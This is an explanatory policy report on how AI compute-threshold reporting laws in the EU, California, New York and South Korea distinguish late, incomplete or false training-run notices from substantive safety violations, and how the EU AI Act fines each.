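# Penalties for late reporting and for dangerous development under AI compute reporting rules

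## What must AI developers report about large training runs, and when?

AI compute reporting rules are laws and proposed laws that require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to tell a public authority about very large training runs, or about the models and companies behind them. During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by passing large amounts of data through the model. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for months.

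A developer commits a reporting violation if it reports to the authority late, incompletely or untruthfully. It commits a substantive violation if it breaks a rule about the development itself, such as a safety duty or an order to stop. Whether the law should punish the two differently depends first on what developers have to report. Among the European Union (EU), California, New York and South Korea, only the EU requires developers to declare to the authority each model whose training passes a set amount of computation. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, including by fines, only since 2 August 2026.

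### Training compute and how developers estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the American state laws set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

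The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the figure. For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. (The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter and token when the model processes the text, and about four when the training procedure corrects the parameters.) A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

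6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

This is close to a real case. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. By this method, finishing the example run in 90 days would take about 9,400 Nvidia H100 chips working at half their peak speed. The Commission accepts either method if the provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For the example, that margin gives a range of about 2.5×10^25 to 4.7×10^25 FLOP, all of which is above the EU threshold.

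*Thomson* (2026), a paper on two much smaller models, includes the developer's own compute calculation. It uses the hardware method to estimate 4.6×10^23 FLOP for the larger model. Running the same chips at full speed would have given 7.1×10^23 FLOP, a ceiling still far below 10^25. The estimate depended heavily on chip utilisation, and measured values gave a figure about 2.2 times as high as a flat assumption of 30%. That difference hardly matters so far below the threshold, but it would determine whether a model close to the threshold exceeded it.

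People disagree about which operations to count. The EU adds together the compute used for pre-training, later fine-tuning, and generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discarded. It excludes, for example, safety evaluations and experiments that only taught the staff something. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and that re-measuring after every round is impractical. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. The choice makes no difference in the 400-billion-parameter example, but it can in a borderline case. A pre-training run of 9×10^24 FLOP followed by 14% more in fine-tuning ends just above 10^25, and it passes that level only after pre-training is over.

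### Why regulators want to hear early

The main argument for a compute threshold is that developers can estimate training compute before training begins. Regulating models by their capabilities would be ideal, but nobody can test those until the model exists. Although compute is a cruder measure, it correlates with capability, and outside parties such as cloud companies can check it without seeing a developer's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold works best as an initial filter to identify the few models that warrant closer examination, with evaluations and risk assessments then determining which precautions those models need.

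Early notice gives the authority time for that closer look before release or wide use. If the developer in the example files on day 14 of its 90-day run, 76 days of training remain, plus whatever time it spends on fine-tuning and testing. Filing on day 39 leaves 51 days of training. If the developer reports only when it releases the product, the authority has no time left, and other companies may already be building on the model.

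### The EU clock, applied to a 90-day run

The example run uses a steady 4×10^23 FLOP a day, so it passes 10^25 FLOP on day 25. The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". Almost any real developer would know before day 25 that the run will meet the threshold, so its deadline would fall earlier than day 39, which is two weeks after the crossing.

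Developers have to reserve thousands of chips and decide how large the model will be before starting a run of this size. The recitals to the AI Act (its explanatory preamble) therefore conclude that providers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins then. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold.

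The same run can therefore have very different deadlines. In this table, day 0 is the start of training.

| What the developer knew | Day it knew | Last day to notify |
|---|---|---|
| It settled the full 90-day plan a month before the start | −30 | −16 |
| It finished its estimate on the day training began | 0 | 14 |
| It planned a 20-day run of 8×10^24 FLOP, then decided on day 18 to carry on to day 90 | 18 | 32 |
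| It learned of the crossing only when it happened | 25 | 39 |

If the notice arrives on day 30, it is 46 days late in the first case, 16 days late in the second, and within the two-week limit in the other two. The filing date and compute figure are the same in all four cases, and only the developer's internal plans differ. Two weeks is also only the upper limit, since the main duty is to notify without delay.

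This reading is open to some argument, because Article 52 joins its two triggers with "or" and a provider might claim that it may wait for the later one. The European Commission reads the duty as covering a threshold crossing that the provider can reasonably foresee as reasonably likely, a looser standard than certain knowledge. Its guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point. But the Commission will base its enforcement on those guidelines, so a cautious developer would report by the earlier date.

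The notice is short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider calculated it. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The provider's safety duties still apply while the Commission considers that argument. If a provider never files a notice, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

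The duty can also fall on a company that modifies someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, the threshold is 1.2×10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

News coverage tends to call all of these laws "reporting requirements", but they contain at least four separate duties:

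- declaring a run or a model to an authority because of its size
- registering the developer, so that the authority knows who is in the business
- publishing a report when a model is released
- reporting an incident after something has gone wrong

Declarations and incident reports have separate deadlines. If a developer misses a declaration, the authority loses time before release. If the developer reports an incident late, the authority remains unaware of harm that has already begun.

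EU law imposes the first and last of these duties on providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, who must notify the Commission and report serious incidents without undue delay. It also requires something close to the third duty, a public summary of training content, for general-purpose models, including many well below 10^25 FLOP.

California does not require developers to notify the state of a training run. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share catastrophic risk assessments with the state, and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The transparency report is due before a developer deploys a new or modified model, according to LegiPlex's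 *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, and incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a "frontier model" and so determine which developers it covers. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the threshold includes computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer can come under the Act by starting a large enough run, because the definition covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

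Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act uses the same 10^26 figure to define a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's. New York adds the second kind of duty, registration. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. For a company's first such model, this filing could come earlier than the EU notice. The statement covers the company's identity,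 contact details and, for privately or closely held firms, its owners, but it does not tell the regulator what the company is training. Developers must also report incidents to the department within 72 hours.

South Korea fits the scheme less well. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice under the Act that combined a compute threshold, generally 10^26 FLOP, with risk criteria. Systems that met the test would need safety measures throughout their lifecycle, and the results would go to the government. Like a declaration, this report would go directly to the authority, but it would cover what the developer has done to control risk. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would finalise the accompanying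 decree largely as drafted and suspend fines for a time.

The example run would trigger a notice in the EU but would not meet the other three thresholds. At the same pace, it would take 250 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The United States once had a federal reporting duty much like the EU's. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to report computing clusters above a certain capacity. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate the computation models use after training, lists the order as revoked.

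### How many models the thresholds cover

The fullest public count, a list by Epoch AI, stops at mid-2025, well over a year ago. It has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that the institute could not rule out. For 10^26 FLOP, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate of two publicly available models as of April 2025. The numbers are certainly higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high of 80. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. These projections are extrapolated from a database of well-known models. They are also not limited to models covered by EU law, which does not apply to a model sold only in China, for example. The Commission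 could provide an official figure, because Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk.

The mid-2025 list also shows that outsiders can learn little about a model's training compute without a declaration. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. Where developers had published too little, it often inferred training compute from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would place the example run anywhere between about 1.6×10^25 and 7.9×10^25 FLOP. For a model nearer the reporting threshold, the authority could not tell whether a notice was due.

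### Why compute is an imperfect proxy for danger

Passing a compute threshold is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold corresponds to different levels of ability over time. A larger training run also does not guarantee a more capable model. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it much better than rivals with smaller training runs, such as GPT-5.

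Missing a dangerous model may be a more serious error than catching a harmless one. *Beyond Training* points out that the thresholds ignore the computation used to run a model after training. A developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In the paper's example, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. That developer would owe no notice under Article 52 unless the Commission designated the model, while the developer of a larger but harmless model could, by day 15, be in breach of its duty to declare it.

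## What separates a late report from a false one, and both from dangerous development?

Violations can concern what the developer told the authority or what it was building, and a developer can comply on one count while failing on the other. Suppose the notice for the 90-day run of 3.6×10^25 FLOP is due by day 14. A developer that files on day 60 but meets every safety duty has committed only a reporting violation. If it files on day 3 and then skips the required safety tests, it has committed a substantive violation, even though it complied with the reporting rules.

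A developer can fail to inform the authority in four ways:

- A late declaration is true but arrives after its deadline.
- An incomplete declaration omits required information without asserting anything false. An EU notice that gives the compute figure but does not explain the calculation is an example.
- A false declaration states something untrue, whether by mistake or on purpose.
- Concealment means deliberately keeping a declarable run or computing site from the authority, by silence or by false statements.

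Setting these against the lawfulness of the work gives the following combinations.

| What the developer told the authority | The development breaks no rule | The development breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, on time | No violation | Substantive violation only, such as a punctual notice for a dangerous model whose developer skips the safety tests |
| The truth, after the deadline | Late declaration only, such as a day-60 notice for a harmless run | Late declaration and substantive violation |
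| The truth, with required information missing | Incomplete declaration only | Incomplete declaration and substantive violation |
| Something untrue | False declaration, and concealment if the aim was to hide the run | The same, plus a substantive violation |
| Nothing | Missing declaration, and concealment if the silence is deliberate | The same, plus a substantive violation |

A single filing can be both late and incomplete, and so fall into more than one row. Whether a filing is incomplete or false also depends on its wording. It is incomplete if the developer leaves the box for its calculation method empty, but false if it gives pre-training compute as the total and leaves out a large round of fine-tuning.

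The right-hand column covers broken rules, including safety rules broken with a model that would never have hurt anyone. It does not cover dangerous models whose developers broke no rule.

### The same run under four kinds of law

Under a pure reporting law, passing the threshold is lawful and the only possible breach is a failure to report properly, so the right-hand column of the table is empty. The revoked Executive Order 14110, which also required companies to report the results of certain safety tests, came close to this. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, noted while the order was in force that any American firm could still legally train a model of any size at any level of risk.

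The EU's AI Act combines a reporting duty with safety duties. Training above 10^25 FLOP is lawful, but the provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The European Commission interprets these duties as beginning when the model meets the threshold, whether or not the Commission knows about the model. In the example, the notice is due by day 14 and the run crosses the threshold on day 25. From day 15 to day 24, a developer that has not given notice can be violating only the reporting duty, because the safety duties have not started. From day 25, it may also be violating the safety duties, or it may be meeting them all and still owe the notice.

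*Certified Safe* proposes a licensing scheme in which a developer planning a run above a large threshold would need a training authorisation before starting. The application would describe the model and include a timeline, estimates of how capabilities will develop, and proof of agreed safety and security measures. A developer that applied two weeks after starting would have trained without permission for two weeks, so its lateness would itself be a substantive violation. Neither the EU nor the American state laws described above work this way.

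Under a compute cap, a training run above the limit is itself a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals relevant to international AI agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. It distinguishes strict thresholds, above which a run is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. The example run would be illegal under two of the four proposals, which set caps at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The other two would require a licence or monitoring, since their regulated thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP and their caps are at 10^27. An accurate, on-time report of this run would satisfy the AI Act, but under a cap of 10^25 FLOP it would disclose a violation.

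A statute that punishes "dangerous development" more heavily than late reporting has to say which rule about development it means, because without such a rule there is no development violation to punish.

### What the developer knew and intended

The table leaves out the developer's state of mind, which matters most for false statements and for silence. Suppose a notice gives 2.0×10^25 FLOP for the run that uses 3.6×10^25. This could have happened in at least four ways.

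- Honest error: the developer measured carefully, but a fault in its logging software, which reasonable checks would not have caught, lost part of the data.
- Negligence: the team assumed a standard rate of chip utilisation although it had measured values to hand, and nobody checked the result.
- Knowledge: the employee who filed the notice knew that the company had since extended the run and sent the old figure anyway.
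- Intent: managers chose the low figure because they wanted the Commission to believe it.

The last case has a plausible motive. When the European Commission weighs a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, it considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument is easier to make at 2.0×10^25 than at 3.6×10^25.

All four declarations are false and leave the authority with the same wrong number. But only the last is clearly concealment, since concealment has to be deliberate. The third is close to it, and an authority would want to know why the employee sent a figure known to be wrong. Article 101 of the AI Act, which governs fines on these providers, sets a lower threshold than concealment. It covers infringements committed intentionally or negligently, so it excludes an honest error that reasonable care would not have prevented.

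The authority can still correct the record without proving fault. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument and it later emerges that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, the provider must notify again, and the Commission may reverse its decision. An accidental error misleads the authority as much as a deliberate one, and the guidelines don't require intent for either step.

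The Commission expects developers to make an estimate before the main run, so a developer that never made one cannot easily claim that it did not know. Its failure to report is negligent, but it is not concealment.

### Why lateness alone is weak evidence of concealment

Regulators can easily establish when a developer filed. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers must submit notifications through a secure platform, EU SEND. It is much harder to establish why a filing was late, because honest developers also miss deadlines when they misread the rule, disagree internally about what to count, or leave the notice with someone who has changed jobs.

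Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 developers owe a notice and four of them want to hide their runs. Twenty-four of the other 96 file late through confusion. Of the four, three eventually file late and one never files. The authority then has 27 late notices, of which three (11%) come from developers that were hiding something. If it treated every late filer as a concealer, it would be wrong about the other 24.

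Now suppose the authority learns which late filers had an internal forecast above the threshold before the deadline and filed only after a leak to the press. If this is true of two of the three concealers and one of the 24 muddlers, then two of those three developers were hiding their runs. That is a much stronger basis for an investigation, though it doesn't prove that any particular one of them was hiding a run.

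Each of these facts alone has an innocent explanation. An internal forecast shows that someone knew the number, but that person may not have known about the duty to report it. Repeated delay may come from a bad compliance department. A filing the day after a leak may have been in preparation for a week, which drafts and emails could confirm. The facts become persuasive together, for example when the person who received the forecast was also responsible for the notice and had filed late twice before.

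Authorities will have to rely on such records for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that every jurisdiction it surveyed depends on compute figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

### Runs that grow past the threshold

Some cases are hard because the developer's plans change. A developer that decides on day 18 to extend its 20-day run to 90 days has until day 32 to notify, and it breaks no rule if it files a true notice by then.

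But suppose the developer had reserved its chips for all 90 days and told its staff that the run would continue if the early results looked good. If crossing the threshold was reasonably likely from the start, the notice was due by day 14, and a filing on day 32 is 18 days late. The Commission's guidelines do not specify how likely a crossing must be. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss placing the notification point where the developer commits resources to pre-training, and they call for more clarity about what counts as reasonable certainty. Such a rule would make the chip reservation important evidence. The developer has made no false declaration in either version, because it has not yet declared anything. It has concealed the run only if it presented the plan as two stages to keep the authority from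 learning about it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its better answers, can push a model over the threshold long after pre-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) doubted that the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would cover reasoning models unless it was read quite broadly. The European Commission adopted a broad reading a few months later. It treats all further development by the same provider, even after release, as development of the same model. It counts any compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, but not compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the answers.

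That exclusion can determine whether a notice is due. Suppose a model has used 9.2×10^24 FLOP and its developer spends another 1.5×10^24 on reinforcement learning. If all of this compute counts, the total is 1.07×10^25 and a notice is due. But if 8×10^23 of the additional compute went into training a separate reward model, the countable total is 9.9×10^24 and no notice is due.

A provider might also argue that reinforcement learning after release does not count towards cumulative compute, because the Act's recitals describe that total as covering activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". A court could agree. If it did not, a provider that had told the Commission about its reading would have filed late without concealing anything. For a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the notice may not be overdue, since the Act gives providers of such models until 2 August 2027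 to comply.

### An estimate that is 20% too low

The Commission's 30% margin for estimates is a share of the reported figure, not of the true total. A reported 1.0×10^25 is acceptable if the true total lies between 0.7×10^25 and 1.3×10^25. An estimate can therefore be up to 23% below the true total or 43% above it, so one that is 20% too low is just within the margin.

In the example run, the developer reports 2.9×10^25 instead of 3.6×10^25. The error has little effect, because the model is above the threshold on either figure and the notice meets the Commission's standard, so it is hard to see what a penalty would be for.

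Closer to the threshold, the same error can stop a developer from filing a notice at all. Suppose a 90-day run will really use 1.2×10^25 FLOP, but the developer estimates 9.6×10^24 and sends no notice. The error is within the margin allowed for estimates, but the guidelines allow no such margin on the threshold itself. Under the guidelines, the developer should also keep monitoring its actual use. At a steady pace the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 75, so a developer that measures properly learns this then and has until day 89 to file. Failing to file is negligent or worse if the developer ignores its own measurements, but it is an honest error if they have the same undetected fault as the estimate.

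The estimate must also reflect the provider's "best judgement", so a developer cannot use the margin to report less than it expects. If its engineers believe the total will be 1.2×10^25 and its managers write down 9.6×10^24, the managers are being dishonest even though the figure is within 30%. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainty, which should help to distinguish an honest estimate from a deliberate understatement.

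The 30% figure appears to be current. The Commission's page for the guidelines showed no revision as of April 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a July 2026 summary of the law that amended the AI Act that summer, lists no change to the compute threshold. (It dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, apparently a slip for 18 July 2025, the date on the document.)

### Training split between clouds or companies

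The EU counts compute per model, so a developer that splits one training run between two cloud companies must add up the operations from both. Leaving out one company's share would make the developer's declaration false. If the remaining share fell below the threshold and the developer therefore filed nothing, it would be unlawfully failing to report.

This distinction matters more under rules that require hardware to be declared. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models training on scattered groups of chips, each too small to meet a proposed hardware reporting threshold. One treaty proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* sets such a threshold at 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The example run needs about 9,400 of them, or roughly 630 sites with 15 chips each, before accounting for losses from slow connections between sites. Unless the agreement counted linked sites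 as one, each site might lawfully go undeclared while the run as a whole broke a cap on training compute. This would be a substantive violation without any late or false hardware declaration.

When companies split the work, it can be unclear who owes the notice. If a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider. If one company works on another's behalf, the compute counts toward the same model. But if company A trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company B later adds 2×10^24, bringing the total to 1.1×10^25, possibly neither owes a notice. Company B used less than a third of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the Commission's indicative test, and company A did none of the extra training.

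If A and B had agreed on this division beforehand, the answer would probably change, because B would then look like A's contractor. The agreement, or its absence, distinguishes a lawful gap from a missing declaration. The Commission decides such questions case by case and also considers who controls the model's weights (the stored parameters).

### Methods that keep the count down

Developers can also get more capability from less of the compute that the rules count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this: extensive fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more computation when the model runs.

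Distillation, a form of reuse, trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less training compute. Researchers citing these experiments suggest that regulators allow for savings of up to about ten times. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to generate private training data. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens for the student, at two operations per parameter and token, that adds 8×10^23 FLOP. If the student's own training uses 4×10^24, its total is 4.8×10^24, less than half the threshold, even if training the teacher took 3.6×10^25. If the developer makes the generated data public, the 8×10^23 isn't counted either.

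The Commission's rules are stricter about reusing a model's weights directly. A developer that starts from existing weights, or merges several models, must include the compute that produced them. This covers much of model expansion, for which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate savings of 20% to 76%. Some advantage remains, because a method that needs fewer operations in total will still produce a lower count.

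They propose counting fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the compute used in the original training. The figure comes from an estimate that a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Reducing error by 2%, about the smallest change they consider statistically detectable, then takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. They wrote the proposal for the American executive order, which did not specify how to treat fine-tuning. The EU has no such minimum for fine-tuning compute.

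A developer that uses any of these methods to stay below the threshold, and counts as the rules require, has not committed a reporting violation. This is not concealment, even if the developer wanted to avoid the notice, because there is no run that it had to declare. Claiming to have distilled a model, when it actually kept training for another month, would be concealment.

A developer could have safety duties for a model below the compute threshold without having to notify the Commission about it. Heim and Koessler point out that compute is only one of several ways to identify a model with systemic risk under the AI Act. A distilled model can also qualify if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But under the Commission's current reading, a developer must notify only if the model meets the compute threshold or is a large enough modification of a model that already has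 such capabilities.

Pistillo and Villalobos would close part of this gap by adjusting the count for the compute saved. But nobody knows the saving precisely, and they acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. With an adjustment of up to ten times, a student model trained with 4.8×10^24 FLOP could count as anything up to 4.8×10^25. The rule would then cover a larger number of dangerous models, but honest developers would also find it harder to know whether they had to report, and more of the missing notices would be mistakes.

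### An accurate notice the day after the authority asks

Suppose the authority asks a developer about a run on day 59, and a complete and accurate declaration arrives on day 60. The declaration is 46 days late but not false, and the authority's question does not restart the deadline. Whether the developer was concealing the run depends on what it did before day 59.

How much credit a developer deserves for filing an overdue notice after an official request depends on what the authority asked and whom it asked. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. A developer that discovers an overdue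 notice while answering a broad request like this may be admitting something the authority had not found, and the notice would then still be a self-report. If the authority names the run and asks why no notice exists, it has probably found the violation already, and the developer deserves much less credit for coming forward.

The reply to the letter is also a separate statement, which can itself be incomplete or false. Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems the AI Office supervises, a company need not answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. Incomplete replies also become punishable when the office requests information by formal decision. Requests to providers of general-purpose models must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's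 first requests for information* that the first requests to these providers were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests.

The accurate notice filed on day 60 is merely late if the developer's emails show that its lawyers discovered the duty on day 58 and began drafting at once. But if the emails show that managers had a finished notice on day 10 and held it back until somebody asked, the same notice is evidence of concealment.

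## How does the EU AI Act punish a late or missing notification?

The AI Act has no separate penalty for a late notice. The European Commission can fine a provider that misses the deadline up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores an official request to make a dangerous model safer. The Commission sets fines case by case and can fine a late filer far less. These rules are enacted law, but no fine under them had become public by early December 2026.

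The Commission and the EU's member states share enforcement of the Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this arrangement a hybrid model. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

### Designating a model without a notice

If the developer of the 90-day run never files, the Commission can still designate the model under Article 52 once it learns about the model. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office.

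Designation makes it harder for a provider that has not filed a notice to argue that its model is an exception, though it is not a fine. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, it also adds little to the provider's duties, which in the Commission's view began when the model met the threshold. A provider that files a notice can argue for an exception in the same filing. Under the text published by the European Commission, a provider whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The request must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, so an argument that the provider could have made in a notice on day 14 may no longer count.

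Before the Commission can punish a missing notification, it has to learn that the model exists. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers and a complaint channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. An engineer who has seen the training logs is probably better able to report a missing notification than a customer, who sees only the finished model.

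### Requests, evaluations and measures

The Commission's three investigative and corrective powers over these providers are to request information, evaluate the model, and request that the provider take measures. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as designed to escalate in sequence. The power to request information is the most useful against a missing notification.

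According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documentation a provider has to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. That wording seems broad enough to cover chip reservations, training logs and internal compute forecasts. The request must set a deadline. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. Before sending a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

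Failing to comply with a request from the Commission is punishable in its own right, so a developer that misses its day-14 notification deadline and then ignores such a request has broken two rules.

Evaluations help less with a missing notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lists access to source code, model weights and the hosting infrastructure, and allows the Commission to ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, or for more. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. But testing a finished model mainly shows what it can do,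 so the Commission would still depend mostly on the developer's records to prove that training used 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

The third power is to request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright policy and the training-data summary
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk
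- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The first item leaves out Article 52, which contains the duty to notify, so the Commission has no obvious power under Article 93 to order a provider to file its notice. This gap probably matters little, because the Commission can request the same compute figures under Article 91 and then designate the model. The Commission could in theory ask the provider to withdraw the model, but Article 93 allows measures only where they are "necessary and appropriate". Withdrawal would be hard to defend on that standard if the provider's only breach was a late notice.

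### One ceiling for four kinds of breach

The Commission can fine a provider that, intentionally or negligently, does any of the following, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, which include both the duty to notify and the safety duties
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
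- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The maximum fine is the same for all four. The Commission can fine a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion up to 3% of that, or €300 million, whether the provider sent a notice a month late or refused to fix a model that an evaluation found dangerous.

The €15 million alternative sets the maximum fine for companies with annual turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle owe €15 million for a late notice, which is 30% of its turnover.

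The maximum fine is the same however the Commission classifies a breach. A false compute figure in the notice itself would fall under the first item, while a false or missing figure in a reply to an official letter would fall under the second.

The Commission can distinguish minor breaches from serious ones only when it sets the amount of the fine. Under Article 101, it must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement, along with proportionality and appropriateness. Suppose the €10 billion provider negligently files 30 days late but meets every safety duty. The breach concerns reporting, lasted a month and probably did little harm, so all three factors support a low fine. If the provider instead ignores a requested safety measure for a year, the same factors support a fine much closer to €300 million.

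Article 101 gives no starting amounts and no percentages for each factor. It includes no explicit reduction for a provider that self-reports, and although a fine requires negligence or intent, it does not specify a higher fine for intent. The Commission could still consider both self-reporting and intent under gravity and proportionality, and very likely would. It must also take account of commitments that a provider has made, either in a code of practice or as binding promises to reduce a systemic risk. Those commitments could help a provider accused of a safety failure, but they are less obviously relevant to a late notice.

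If the provider files late and then gives a misleading answer, the article also leaves unclear whether the Commission could fine it up to €300 million in total or for each breach. A provider can challenge any fine before the Court of Justice, but the Court may increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

The AI Act has no usable daily penalty for lateness. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the EU's term for a penalty that accrues over time, when it lists the factors for setting an amount. But it does not expressly empower the Commission to impose one, and it sets no rate. The implementing regulation repeats the term in its rules on time limits, also without a rate. As the text stands, each extra day of lateness can increase the fine only by adding to the infringement's duration, which the Commission considers when setting the amount.

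### Lower ceilings elsewhere in EU law

EU legislators sometimes set a lower ceiling for reporting failures. Article 99 of the Act, which covers AI systems such as software for screening job applicants, has three penalty tiers. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) gives their ceilings as 7% of turnover or €35 million, 3% or €15 million, and 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher in each case. The highest tier applies to prohibited uses of AI.

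The lowest tier applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that a company gives to national authorities or certification bodies in reply to a request, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which shows the article as amended in 2026, still has the €7.5 million figure. So a company with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €100 million for misleading a national authority about a recruitment tool, and up to €300 million for misleading the Commission about a general-purpose model. The difference may be justified because a false answer about a frontier model could hide a much larger danger, but Article 101 applies the higher figure to trivial omissions too.

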